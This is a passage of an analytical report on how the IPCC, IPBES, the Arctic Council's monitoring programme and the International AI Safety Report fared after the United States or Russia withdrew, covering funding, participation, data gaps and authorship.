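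The countries that wanted later reports may get them because governments have not agreed on a timetable. Skea said in April 2026 that the reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments chose a timetable before the end of 2026. Until then the panel could plan one year at a time, but the competing schedules diverge during 2027, when authors need to know the dates of their meetings and reviews. In December governments postponed the decision until the Singapore session in March 2027. The faster schedule may still be possible, because the authors had been working to something close to it, but the deadline Skea gave has passed.

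If they do, negotiators at the stocktake will have to use other sources, such as UNEP's yearly reports on emissions or the IPCC's own report on cities, due in 2027. De Pryck thinks these could partly fill the gap, while Hare fears they would let in "so-called science". The effect on policy is easy to exaggerate. Matti Goldberg of the Woodwell Climate Research Center, a former official at the climate convention's secretariat, expects reports in 2028 to put more pressure on countries but not to change the interests they bring to the talks.

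### Who was missing in December

Both camps say they want poorer countries to participate fully, but the panel's recent sessions have made this difficult. When the panel met online in December 2026, fewer than ten African countries managed to join. In their letter before the meeting, African governments had mentioned poor electricity and internet connections, time zones and a lack of suitable rooms. Chad's negotiator, Hamid Abakar Souleymane, told Carbon Brief that the low turnout raised concerns about "equitable participation".

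The panel decides by consensus, but a government that cannot connect to a meeting has no way to object. The governments that did connect agreed on a budget and put off the timetable, and most of Africa had no say in either. Some of the absent countries had been asking for a slower schedule for two years because they lacked the capacity to keep up. African scientists are better represented in the panel's writing than their governments were in that week's decisions, since 17 percent of the authors and review editors in Working Group III come from Africa, according to the IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026).

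The panel met online partly to save money and partly because the year-end budget deadline left little time to organise another meeting in person. But the secretariat's planned spending cuts would make online sessions common, and governments had already argued about meeting online in Bangkok. France wanted to hold the briefings before each plenary online, at almost no cost, instead of spending CHF 530,000 to hold one in person. Kenya replied that virtual formats would only entrench inequity. Saudi Arabia added that hybrid meetings favour rich countries, which can afford to send people in person.

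Meeting in person does not guarantee inclusion either. Ligaiula (2026) reports in *Chair Skea warns against excluding vulnerable nations from IPCC decisions* that the Addis Ababa talks ran past their closing time and many delegates from small and vulnerable countries had to leave for home. The same thing had happened in Hangzhou, where the panel took its final decisions after some delegates had left. Ending on time would help these countries at no cost to the trust fund, but the panel can hardly promise that while the timetable is unsettled.

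The December session still excluded far more of Africa than an overrun would have, and it saved fairly little money. At the secretariat's usual rates for travel and daily costs, a three-day in-person session with 120 funded journeys would have cost about CHF 690,000, a little under half of what the United States paid in 2024.

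## The biodiversity panel after the United States announced its exit

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) had much less difficulty in 2026 than its climate counterpart. It met in Manchester from 3 to 8 February, four weeks after President Trump ordered the United States to leave. Its members approved a new report, elected a new expert panel and adopted budgets up to 2028.

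### Members and money

Governments founded IPBES in 2012 to do for biodiversity roughly what the IPCC does for climate. It has 153 members, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–9 February 2026* (2026), and a secretariat in Bonn. Its approval procedure and voluntary funding are much like the IPCC's.

The United States was a founding member of IPBES. In 2024 it gave about $1.2 million, more than any other country, according to Carbon Brief's *Cropped 11 February 2026* (2026). That equals about 14 percent of the provisional 2021 budget of $8.7 million reported in IPBES's *Financial and budgetary arrangements for the Platform* (2021).

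The country's in-kind support was mostly people, so its monetary value is hard to estimate. Luthando Dziba, who heads the secretariat, told Carbon Brief that American experts had led assessments and served on the platform's official bodies. He considered their possible loss a bigger problem than the money, since another donor can always cover a funding gap. Pamela McElwee, who helped American scientists join the IPCC's author teams, wants to arrange something similar for IPBES.

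IPBES was short of money long before Trump's order. Pledges were so low at its 2017 plenary that members adopted a budget with no money to start any of the pending assessments, the SDG Knowledge Hub reported. According to IDDRI, a French policy institute, the countries that paid resented carrying the cost alone, while those that didn't suspected the donors of wanting to shrink the programme.

### How much of the gap other donors filled

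By October 2025 the United States had paid nothing for the year, but IPBES had received about $1.2 million more from its donors than in 2024. Britain raised its contribution from about $367,000 to more than $1.7 million. The European Union, which had given nothing in 2024, paid about $2.7 million.

These figures are less reassuring than they look. Britain and the EU together added about $4 million, which should have raised IPBES's income by some $2.8 million even without the American money. The total rose by only $1.2 million, so the other donors must have paid about $1.6 million less than the year before, although some may only have been late. The EU also tends to pay for several years at once, so its 2025 payment may have to cover later years too.

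In Manchester, IPBES chair David Obura told delegates that the platform needed to raise $2.5 million a year to close its funding gap. He linked the gap to the American withdrawal, but the last American payment would have covered just under half of it.

At the opening session, France offered an additional €300,000, and for 2026 Japan offered $200,000 and Britain £500,000. Japan also promised to keep supporting the technical support unit for scenarios and models. The cash came to about $1.2 million at the exchange rates of the time, or half the gap. However, only France called its money additional. Britain had given £1.3 million in 2025, so its new pledge was a cut of more than 60 percent unless it pays more later. If only the French money counts as new, the pledges filled about a seventh of the gap.

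Members then adopted revised budgets for 2026 and 2027 and a provisional one for 2028. The same decision "notes with concern" how few of them contribute and asks Dziba to look for ways to strengthen the secretariat's fundraising, which could start with filling the fundraising post. That post had been vacant for several years, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 4 February 2026* (2026).

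The new members are weak evidence that countries rallied in response to the American exit. Delegates welcomed Malta, Cyprus, Poland, Iceland and Rwanda on the first day and Slovenia on the last, after which all 27 EU states were members. But Malta, Cyprus and Poland had joined in 2025, before Trump's order. Britain had also agreed before the order to host the meeting, and nobody had yet offered to host the next meeting.

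### The work that members postponed

IPBES didn't cancel any assessment already under way, but its members postponed choosing a new one until their next plenary, planned for October 2027. The shortlist was pollution, poverty, cities and climate change, with pollution the clear favourite.

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 5 February 2026* (2026) records that Obura advised against starting a new assessment, partly because IPBES's finances had worsened since its 2023 plenary. He also wanted time to consider an outside review that had found governments made too little use of IPBES reports. Members asked for a study of cheaper formats, including short reports that draw on finished assessments. Fast-track assessments already cost half as much as ordinary ones.

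Experts were due to finish another assessment, on how to monitor biodiversity, in 2026, but governments will not consider it until the October 2027 plenary. The stated reason is the difficulty of organising two plenaries in one year. Money is presumably part of that difficulty, but there is little to connect the delay with the United States in particular.

### Obura's claim about where the damage falls

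Obura, a Kenyan coral reef ecologist, discussed the American exit in an interview with Carbon Brief during the meeting (*IPBES chair Dr David Obura*, 2026). He said that a country's departure "has no impact on the plenary itself", because that country no longer takes part in the decisions, and that the science and procedures remain the same. In his view the harm comes afterwards, because many of the recommendations depend on governments to create the right conditions, and "the whole system suffers" when major economies fail to do so.

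He said this on 5 February, three days before the meeting ended, when delegates were still arguing over the summary of the business and biodiversity assessment. The assessment explains how companies can measure their effects on nature and their dependence on it. *At the interface of science and policy*, an observer's account from the Nature-based Solutions Initiative, describes the procedure. A delegate proposes a change, and the authors say from the stage whether the evidence supports it. Disputed words stay in brackets until the chair believes everyone agrees on the paragraph.

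One dispute was over whether to mention climate change in the first key message. On 4 February some delegations asked to delete it, arguing that the text should focus on biodiversity loss. Others wanted to keep it and add pollution, but members took it out.

The argument resumed over the second message, about what prevents companies from halting the loss of nature. Several members wanted to mention the "interconnected crises of climate change and pollution", and the authors agreed. The following evening, Obura led an informal meeting on this and three other disputes. Some participants wanted to replace "crises" with "challenges", but others rejected the change. *IPBES 12 Highlights* (Bansard, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) reports the compromise, "addressing the interconnection with climate change and pollution". Members also agreed to mention climate change in the tenth message, so two key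 messages kept a reference to it after it was removed from another.

The Bulletin does not name the delegations that wanted the deletions, but none was American, because the United States had sent nobody. Members also argued over human rights, the consent of Indigenous peoples and whether to print figures for harmful subsidies to particular sectors. One observer feared the "IPCC-ification of IPBES". The plenary still had its usual disputes without the Americans, and to that extent the record supports Obura.

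The absence of the United States may have helped the meeting. On the opening day the country had only announced its intention to leave, so it was apparently still a member on paper. Bansard and colleagues report the legal adviser's explanation that a member withdraws by notifying the secretariat. A delegation as hostile as the one at the GEO-7 talks in Nairobi would probably have joined the opponents of the climate references and might have blocked the whole summary.

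The lost money also mattered. On the day of the interview, Obura himself cited the platform's finances as a reason not to begin a new assessment. His claim holds for the procedure and perhaps for the wording of the summary, but not for the decision about future work.

The second half of his argument is stronger, although it concerns American policy more than membership. Acting on the business report depends on governments changing regulations and incentives, and when a large economy refuses, companies everywhere can more easily carry on as before. But the United States could have refused even if it had remained a member. It has never ratified the UN biodiversity convention, whose members are among the main users of IPBES reports. Many governments that remain in IPBES also neglect its findings. In Manchester, the Latin American and Caribbean countries called uptake one of the platform's "greatest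 challenges".

American companies may use the report anyway. Several major economies now require companies to monitor and reduce their damage to the environment, so an Ohio firm that sells in Europe could need the report's methods regardless of the US government's position on them.

Members agreed to count new policies and official decisions that explicitly cite or apply IPBES findings. The count could eventually test Obura's claim, if it shows whether use of the findings falls mainly in the United States or elsewhere too.

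### Why Manchester ended in agreement

The American absence cannot explain why IPBES reached agreement and the IPCC did not, because the United States stayed away from both.

The size of the financial loss explains only a little more. The United States supplied about 27 percent of the IPCC's income in 2024, probably a larger share than at IPBES. IPBES's income rose in 2025 while the IPCC's fell, which must have made budget talks easier at IPBES. But something other than a shortage of money blocked the IPCC's budget.

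The low stakes explain more of why the Manchester meeting was easier, since a guide to measuring a company's effects on nature does not judge any country's performance. The previous IPBES plenary, in Namibia in December 2024, is a useful comparison because the rules were the same and an American delegation attended. Members had two broad assessments to approve, including one on the links between biodiversity, water, food and health. IISD's *IPBES assessments seek to inform action to combat biodiversity loss* reports that the meeting was "unprecedentedly challenging" and that several states complained of a "loss of trust". Manchester was easier without the Americans, but it also had only one report to approve, on a narrower subject, and the secretariat had saved time by collecting governments' comments on other documents in advance.

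The timetable also helped IPBES, which could postpone its hardest choice until 2027 because the assessments already in progress would keep its authors busy. The IPCC's authors need their report dates soon.

Members agreed in Manchester that IPBES should time its plenaries so that environmental treaty bodies can consider the reports promptly. Saudi Arabia and India have resisted much the same idea at the IPCC. Their objection there is unlikely to be only a matter of principle, since members accepted the idea at IPBES, where the timing of a plenary poses little threat to anyone.

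Members' interests happened to coincide on the work programme, though they had not always done so. At the 2016 plenary, according to Third World Network, African and Latin American countries wanted equal treatment for all the proposed topics, while the United States and Canada wanted to concentrate scarce money and experts on global assessments. Ten years later, members chose a pause without the United States there to argue for restraint. A pause saves donors money and gives small delegations less to read and negotiate.

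The low stakes and the option to wait are the most convincing explanations, but they are hard to separate on the evidence of one meeting. Neither will apply to the largest report that IPBES is now preparing.

### The second global assessment

IPBES plans to complete its second global assessment of biodiversity in 2028, following the first in 2019. According to IPBES's *Matters Related to UNFCCC and Other International Bodies* (2026), the new assessment will have a similar scope but will also assess progress towards the targets that governments set themselves in the Global Biodiversity Framework, the 2022 agreement to halt and reverse the loss of nature by 2030. Obura already thinks governments will miss the 2030 goal for some ecosystems, including coral reefs.

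The assessment will need money in 2026, 2027 and 2028, so its funding will show whether the extra European contributions continue beyond one year. Switzerland has offered useful but limited help: it would host one workshop on biodiversity and climate change for the assessment and pay for eligible participants' travel.

It will also show how much American expertise IPBES has kept. The business assessment was almost finished when Trump gave his order, so its author list is weak evidence of that. Data may also be a problem. Dialogue Earth's *Trump abandons international climate, biodiversity and energy bodies* warns that the wider American retreat could do major damage to species monitoring, especially in the global south. The same order covers the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which supports such monitoring and whose fifth-largest contributor is the United States. Gaps in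 monitoring data would weaken later assessments even if every American author stayed.

If higher stakes make approval harder, the session planned for the second half of 2028 will be much harder than Manchester. Governments will have to agree, line by line, on a summary of how far they have fallen short of their own promises. They will also be discussing what should replace the framework after 2030. New targets that draw on the assessment would be far better evidence of its influence than an approved summary. The American position in the talks on those targets will test Obura's argument about damage after the plenary.

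## Arctic assessments without Russia since 2022

Russia's absence, like that of the United States, has weakened international assessments. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, scientists in other countries have received much less data from the Russian Arctic. The programme that assesses the region's climate still has money, authors and governments to approve its summaries, but it has less evidence about roughly half of the land it covers.

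### The council and its monitoring programme

The Arctic Council is a forum for the eight states with Arctic territory: Canada, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway, Russia, Sweden and the United States. They set it up in 1996 to work together on the environment and sustainable development, and left military security out of its mandate. Six organisations of Indigenous peoples take part alongside the governments. The council decides by consensus, and its six working groups carry out most of its work.

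One of these groups, the Arctic Monitoring and Assessment Programme (AMAP), reports on pollution and climate change. Its procedure is similar to the IPCC's, and the governments' heads of delegation approve its summaries for policymakers. According to the work plan AMAP (2025) presented to the council, Norway provides the core funding for the small secretariat in Tromsø, and countries support their own experts. Russia therefore could not have hurt AMAP much by withholding money.

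AMAP depends far more on Russian measurements. Russia contains half of the Arctic and around 60 percent of the world's permafrost, ground that stays frozen for at least two years (Rees and Büntgen, *Russian dilemma for global arctic science*, 2024). It also has roughly half of the Arctic Ocean's coastline. (Bellona's *Monthly highlights from the Russian Arctic, March 2025* (2025) gives a share of about a third, but includes the economic zone at sea.) Permafrost releases carbon dioxide and methane as it thaws. Schuur, Pallandt and Göckede (2024), in *Russian collaboration loss risks permafrost carbon emissions network*, expect these emissions to accelerate future climate change by 10 to 20 percent.

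### Seven members stop meeting the eighth

On 3 March 2022, the seven Arctic Council members other than Russia condemned the invasion of Ukraine in a joint statement (Global Affairs Canada, *Joint statement on Arctic Council cooperation following Russia's invasion of Ukraine*, 2022). They also said they were "temporarily pausing participation in all meetings of the Council and its subsidiary bodies" (High North News, *Russian Invasion of Ukraine*). Russia itself remained a member and held the council's rotating chair at the time.

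*Revitalizing the Arctic Council* (Balton and Haig, 2026) describes how work resumed in stages. In June 2022 the seven members other than Russia restarted the projects that had no direct Russian participation, about 60 percent of the total. Norway took over the chair in May 2023 after quiet talks with Moscow. According to IASC's *Arctic Council advances resumption of project level work*, all eight members then agreed to let the working groups make decisions in writing and, in February 2024, to let them meet by video. In May 2025 the council approved 41 projects for the next two years, including its first new ones since the invasion.

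The recovery has made little further progress. When the Arctic Council turned 30 in September 2026, Kommersant's *Семь бед, один совет* (2026) described much of its activity as frozen. In *专家：北极理事会框架内目前不大可能开展全面对话* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that Irina Strelnikova, an Arctic specialist at Russia's Higher School of Economics, thought it almost impossible that substantive dialogue would restart soon.

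Russia still has a say in the Arctic Council, which it would have given up by leaving, and the council can't expel it without its consent. In 2025 Russia blocked a plan for the Netherlands to host a workshop on search and rescue.

Only the United States can end its absence from the IPCC, whereas the seven other Arctic states could restore much of the contact with Russia in the Arctic themselves. They have held back because they do not want to normalise relations during the war. Balton and Haig point out that the same governments meet Russian officials in person elsewhere, for example at yearly conferences on fishing in the central Arctic Ocean. Rolf Rødven, AMAP's executive secretary, said in a 2026 podcast, The Circumpolar's *AMAP and the climate data dilemma*, that Russia had been "very constructive" in offering data since work resumed.

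Russia did not choose the pause, as a Russian foreign ministry official said in August 2026 (RIA Novosti, *В МИД прокомментировали затянувшуюся паузу в работе Арктического совета*, 2026), but it did choose the invasion that caused it. Russia also left a similar forum for the Barents region in September 2023, and Lincoln Daily News' *West, Russia manage limited cooperation in Arctic despite chill in ties* reports that it suspended its payments to the Arctic Council in February 2024 until "real work" resumed. According to Bellona, some Russian companies have stopped publishing their annual reports, and the country has banned or closed independent environmental groups.

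### How losing stations skews an average

No network of stations covers the whole Arctic, so scientists use data from existing stations to estimate conditions elsewhere. This works only if the stations are a fair sample of the region.

Suppose ten Arctic stations record their average temperature for a year. Three are in Siberia, at −14°C, and seven are elsewhere, at −4°C, so the average of all ten is −7°C. Without the Siberian stations it is −4°C, and the Arctic seems three degrees warmer although nothing in it has changed. The average is skewed because the missing stations are colder than the rest. Losing three stations at random would make the average less certain but would not push it in a predictable direction.

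In *Towards an increasingly biased view on Arctic change* (Nature Climate Change, 2024), López-Blanco, Topp-Jørgensen and colleagues estimated the size of this effect for INTERACT, the largest network of research stations in the far north. Their study covers 60 stations north of 59 degrees latitude, 17 of them in Russia. Harvard International Review's *Freezing Relations* reports that INTERACT had paused its Russian stations.

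López-Blanco and colleagues used eight climate models instead of the stations' own readings, because the models calculate conditions everywhere and nobody has readings from the whole Arctic. For each of eight variables, they compared the model values at the station sites with those for the whole region, averaged over 2016 to 2020, once with the Russian stations and once without them.

They measured the mismatch with a statistic called D. To see how it works, pick a temperature such as −10°C, and find the share of stations that are colder and the share of the Arctic that is colder. D is the largest gap between the two shares at any temperature:

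D = max |F_stations(x) − F_Arctic(x)|

Here F(x) is the share of places with a value of x or less. D is 0 if the stations match the region perfectly and 1 if the two have no values in common. For comparison, the study also gives D between today's Arctic and the Arctic of 2096 to 2100 under a very high emissions scenario.

| Variable | Mismatch with Russian stations | Mismatch without them | Projected change by 2100 |
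|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Precipitation | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Snow depth | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Soil moisture | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Plant biomass | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Soil carbon | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Plant growth | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Carbon released by decay | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

Without Russia's stations, the mismatch between the network and the Arctic as a whole grows for every variable, by between about a third and 86 percent. The effect on plant biomass is large because Russia has about half of the network's stations in the northern forest zone, including all of those in the vast Siberian taiga. The full network's median biomass was 38 percent below the Arctic median, and without Russia it is 71 percent below. Most of the temperature bias was already present in the full network, whose median was 2.4°C too warm, compared with 3.1°C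 without Russia.

According to figures from López-Blanco and colleagues, losing the Russian stations adds a mismatch equal to only about a quarter of the change projected over almost 80 years for precipitation, two-fifths for biomass and a tenth for temperature. They write that for precipitation and biomass the increase is similar in size to the projected change, but only the total mismatch, which includes the bias the network already had, is close to that size. For soil carbon, the added mismatch alone is larger than the projected change, mainly because the models project so little change.

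The study compares the sizes of two differences and does not find a shift back in time. The remaining stations are warmer and wetter than the Arctic as a whole, so in those respects they resemble the future Arctic more than the past one. Rødven seems to have misread the comparison when he said on the podcast that without the Russian data, scientists would describe today's climate as it was in the 1950s.

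The study also assumes the complete loss of Russian data, which has not happened. Dmitry Streletskiy of George Washington University, who works with another permafrost monitoring network, told The Japan Times (2024) that about 55 of its nearly 80 Russian sites normally share data each year. By January 2024, 37 had sent their figures for 2023, and more may have followed.

A biased sample can still give an accurate trend. A station in an unusually warm place can record the right amount of warming if scientists compare its readings with its own earlier ones. Trends become less accurate when Siberia changes differently from Alaska or Scandinavia and nobody outside Russia can detect the difference.

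Part of the problem predates the war. *Increases in Arctic Extreme Climatic Events Are Linked to Negative Fitness Effects* refers to a finding that 31 percent of the studies cited in research on Arctic land come from within 50 kilometres of two stations, one in Alaska and one in Sweden. Russian records of pollution in people and wildlife, AMAP's other main subject, were also sparse. Most of the Russian pollution studies date from the 1990s, according to *Forty-Year Biomonitoring of Environmental Contaminants in Russian Arctic*, and only isolated projects followed a large survey in 2001–2004.

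### What can replace the missing measurements

Satellites can track sea ice, snow cover and wildfires without anyone on the ground in Russia, but they are much less useful for measuring the carbon that thawing soil releases. According to Schuur and colleagues, satellites that detect greenhouse gases need sunlight, which limits their use at high latitudes, and scientists have to use models to infer emissions from the readings. A Google-funded project is using AI to sharpen satellite images of permafrost, according to Mongabay's *Freeze on Russian collaboration disrupts urgently needed permafrost data flow* (2024), but Schuur told Mongabay that researchers still need current ground measurements.

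Much of the satellite data comes from the United States, which is now cutting its climate monitoring. Rødven warned that scientists would have to calibrate European satellites, partly against ground measurements, before using them in place of American ones. AMAP may therefore lose some of its best substitute for Russian data while still needing it.

New stations outside Russia help a little. The Woodwell Climate Research Center moved a $41 million permafrost project from Russia to Canada and Alaska, Harvard International Review reports. Schuur and colleagues calculated that the network of sites measuring carbon flow between land and air represents 55 percent of the variety of Arctic landscapes with its 27 Russian sites, and 36 percent without them. Building 27 new sites in North America would raise the figure to 43 percent, recovering a little over a third of the loss. Adding more sites there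 could not recover all of it, because some Russian landscapes have no counterpart in North America.

Thomas Homer-Dixon, a Canadian researcher, is more hopeful. In *Permafrost is an undefined variable in the climate equation*, published in Physics Today, he suggests that with enough stations in Canada, Alaska and Scandinavia, scientists could find places similar to Siberia and use satellite data to make estimates. He calls this a guess, and the calculation by Schuur and colleagues counts against it.

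Climate models can estimate conditions across all of Siberia, but scientists need ground data to check the estimates. López-Blanco and colleagues note that models have overestimated how far the treeline moves by a factor of up to 2,000. Older records are more reliable than models but can't show what is happening now. Researchers at Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute can still learn a lot about the past from its many archived samples from the Russian tundra, but they can't use them to tell whether the ground thawed faster in 2025.

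Informal contact is the only substitute that brings new measurements from Russia. Western institutions are generally not allowed to work with Russian ones, but most tolerate contact between individual scientists, according to Rees and Büntgen. They warn that these contacts fade quickly unless scientists maintain them. Sanctions make it hard for Russian researchers to get equipment, and some researchers are probably afraid to be seen working with colleagues in "unfriendly" countries.

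Official channels may last longer than those that depend on personal friendships. Russia has continued to share weather data through the World Meteorological Organization during the war, so Streletskiy's proposal for a similar UN system covering the most important climate measurements looks like the best long-term solution.

### A finished report with weaker evidence

AMAP finished its second climate update, but says the pause in the council's work delayed it by a year. A Russian delegate sat in the working group while experts prepared the report, and a summary for policymakers came out in May 2025. AMAP had planned to present the summary to ministers that month, but officials met by video instead, and the Trump administration objected to any direct mention of "climate change" in the meeting's joint statement.

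Some findings depend on Russian ground data much more than others. AMAP's *Arctic Climate Change Update 2024* reports that the Arctic warmed three times faster than the global average between 1979 and 2023. That finding should be fairly reliable, because Russian weather data still arrive. The summary also reports record permafrost temperatures in 2022 at 11 of the 25 sites monitored, but 25 sites are few for such a large and varied region. It still includes Russian sites in its record of summer thaw depth, which runs to 2023.

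An assessment can therefore pass all four tests, of funding, authorship, fairness and use, and still describe the world less accurately than the one before it. A state can withdraw its data separately from its money. Russia has stopped paying the council but offers data, while another state might pay in full and share nothing. A similar gap can arise with evidence about AI models that only their developers hold. Missing money shows up in the accounts within a year, but readers of a summary may never notice that the measurements behind it are less complete.

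Assessment bodies could print, next to each finding, how much of the region the data represent. Schuur and colleagues have shown how to calculate such a figure for carbon emissions. AMAP could include it in the summary of its third climate update, planned for 2027.

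## The International AI Safety Report without United States backing

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, hold much of the evidence that the International AI Safety Report assesses. Most of them are American, so the report depends on the United States somewhat as Arctic assessments depend on Russia. The US government declined to back the second edition in February 2026, but the report continued to receive evidence. American companies reviewed the drafts, and many of the writers came from American universities.

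### A chair with the final say

The report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where 30 countries agreed to have experts assess the risks of the most advanced AI. As host, Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to lead the work, according to the UK government's web page for the first edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025*. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The reports cover what general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task) can do, what risks it poses and how developers and governments can reduce them. They don't recommend policies.

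The UK government said the IPCC's practice helped inspire the guiding principles. However, the rules in the government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) give the chair far more authority than anyone has at the IPCC. The chair decides the scope, picks the writers and settles the final wording. A secretariat in Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs the process with staff from Mila, the research institute Bengio founded in Montreal.

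Governments each nominate one person to an advisory panel, which meets at least twice during the writing of a report and comments on drafts. If the panel can't agree on a point, Bengio decides, and members who still object can have their views printed in a footnote or an appendix. Governments do not approve the text line by line. Britain wrote these rules for the first report, and the second edition followed much the same pattern. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that the panel "provided technical feedback only".

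Governments therefore cannot block the text, as several did with the GEO-7 summary, but they also do not have to stand by it. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of Bengio or of the governments that supported it. Many panel members are not officials. Japan's nominee to the first panel was a Sony executive, and Spain's ran a research institute. By nominating an expert, a country shows some goodwill toward the report but does not endorse any of its findings.

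### What the United States declined to do

Saif Khan of the US Commerce Department sat on the panel for the first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). By July 2025, Abby Warren, a lawyer at the same department, held that seat, according to the membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio's team then published two short updates, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) on capabilities and *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) on safeguards. Both give the number of countries on the panel as 30. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the second edition, gives it as 29.

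| Date | Document | Countries | American nominee |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | First edition | 30 | Saif Khan |
| July 2025 | British list of members | 30 | Abby Warren |
| October 2025 | First update | 30 | No names given |
| November 2025 | Second update | 30 | No names given |
| February 2026 | Second edition | 29 | None |

The 29 countries with nominees in the second edition are those of the first edition without the United States. The change is easy to miss because the second edition refers to nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is correct, since 29 countries and three organisations make 32. The official press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, uses the same phrase.

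More than five months into President Trump's second term, the United States still had a nominee, Warren, who was new and so was presumably chosen by someone in the new administration. The figures also suggest that the country left after November 2025, but this is less certain because the updates may have repeated an old number. In July, the British list counted Australia and the Philippines among the 30 even though they had yet to nominate anyone.

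Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that the United States had declined to back the report. He said the government had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The published rules don't mention signing, and no state signs the text, so "declined to back" probably means only that the government did not want its name, or its nominee's, in the list of panel members. The United States also gave up the panel's other job of sharing and promoting the findings at home.

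The lack of United States backing did much less damage than the American objection in Nairobi, which helped leave other governments without a summary of GEO-7. But it was also less informative than the American entries in the 2008 agriculture annex. A footnote would have shown which findings, if any, the United States disputed.

The Commerce Department did not respond when a journalist asked about the decision. The closest thing to an explanation is a speech from later that month, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), though it does not mention the report. Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, told the summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He also argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

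His first objection fits the report poorly, because the report makes no recommendations and is not binding. The second fits better, because the report is about risks. But that attitude was already a year old by then. Vice President JD Vance had told the Paris summit in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (Axios, 2025), and the United States stayed on the panel for months afterwards.

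The administration most likely objected to an international assessment of AI's risks as such, more than to anything in the draft. The decision may have been part of the wider retreat that produced the January 2026 order to leave 66 organisations, but the administration was not avoiding every international text on AI. On 19 February it endorsed the New Delhi summit declaration, which is mostly about access, growth and voluntary cooperation. Brookings, a Washington think tank, found the endorsement noteworthy because the United States had not joined the Paris statement.

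### Twenty of the 60 writers and advisers

The second edition names 60 people as chair, writers or advisers, not counting the panel and the secretariat. The table groups them by the country where their institution is headquartered, which is not always where they live.

| Country of institution | Chair and writers | Advisers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| United Kingdom | 11 | 4 | 15 |
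| Canada | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Germany | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| France | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| China | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Five other countries | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Independent, international or unclear | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| **All** | **34** | **26** | **60** |

The United States still supplies the most experts, with a third of the total, down from 43 percent (27 of 63) in the first edition. Nearly all of the decline was among the writers, where the number of Americans fell from 16 of 31 to 11 of 34.

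Only 13 of the 28 members of the first writing group took part in the second edition. Five of the 16 at American institutions returned, compared with eight of the 12 others. The US government could not have caused this difference just by refusing to nominate anyone, because Bengio chooses the writers. Pamela McElwee worried that the government might put pressure on American scientists who write for the IPCC, and some AI researchers may have had the same concern. They may equally have changed jobs or run out of time. No published source establishes why they did not return.

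No writer or adviser on either edition came from a US federal agency, so the government had no staff to withdraw, unlike at the IPCC.

The team's makeup is a bigger problem for the report's legitimacy outside the rich countries. American and British institutions account for 35 of its 60 members. Only five clearly work in the global south, three of them in China, and no African institution appears. A similar count puts 42 percent of the IPCC's current authors in the global south. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda do have nominees on the advisory panel, but the nominees can only comment on what others have written.

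### What American companies supply

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the second edition. OpenAI, a leading American developer, had not reviewed the first edition and joined in the same year that the report lost the US government's backing. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, reviewed the first edition but not the second, and no other Chinese company took its place. Elon Musk's xAI is not listed as a reviewer of either edition.

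Reviewers can only suggest changes, and the writers decide whether to accept them. Companies have more influence as sources of evidence than as reviewers. Just before the first edition came out, OpenAI released early test results for its o3 model, and Bengio added a note on them because they were far better than any earlier model's. He had no public information about how o3 performed on real work, so he had to rely on what the company chose to share.

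The November 2025 update has a similar weakness. One of its charts shows that attackers given ten attempts can trick a model into ignoring its safeguards about half the time, but the developers supplied those rates. The update also describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened protections on new models because, after internal testing, they could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Outsiders know about those tests only because the companies disclosed them.

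This supply doesn't depend on whether the United States has a seat on the panel, but the US government could still interrupt it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that at the end of June the Commerce Department lifted restrictions on two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after repeated changes of course. If such restrictions kept researchers from testing a model independently, Bengio's team would have little besides the developer's own account, which would hurt the report much more than the lack of a US panel member does.

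### Britain pays, for now

The report seems to have had no American funding to lose. Britain commissioned it and does most of the administrative work. The first edition named 10 secretariat staff, eight from the AI Security Institute and two from Mila. The second named 14, nine from the institute and five from Mila, so the secretariat grew while the United States was leaving.

The report's cost is hard to estimate because the institute funds it from the same money as its testing and research. CFG, a Brussels think tank, lists £100 million for the institute in an early comparison and describes the funding as secure until 2030. The report is presumably a small item, which makes it affordable but also easy to cut if a future minister loses interest.

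In January 2025 the UK government promised to provide the secretariat until the countries involved agreed on "a suitable long-term international home". In the same press release Clara Chappaz, then the French minister for AI, said the work had to continue in the long term. A year later Britain was still the host. The promise has no end date. This is reassuring as long as Britain keeps it, but it gives other countries little reason to offer money or a building.

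NASA's exit from the IPCC's emissions unit showed how vulnerable an office can be when it depends on one country. If Britain withdrew, the AI report would lose nearly two-thirds of its secretariat and have no trust fund to support the work until a new sponsor took over. For now, the report easily passes the first of the four tests, which is whether someone is paying for the work, but it relies on Britain far more than the IPCC ever relied on the United States.

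### Six subjects that disappeared

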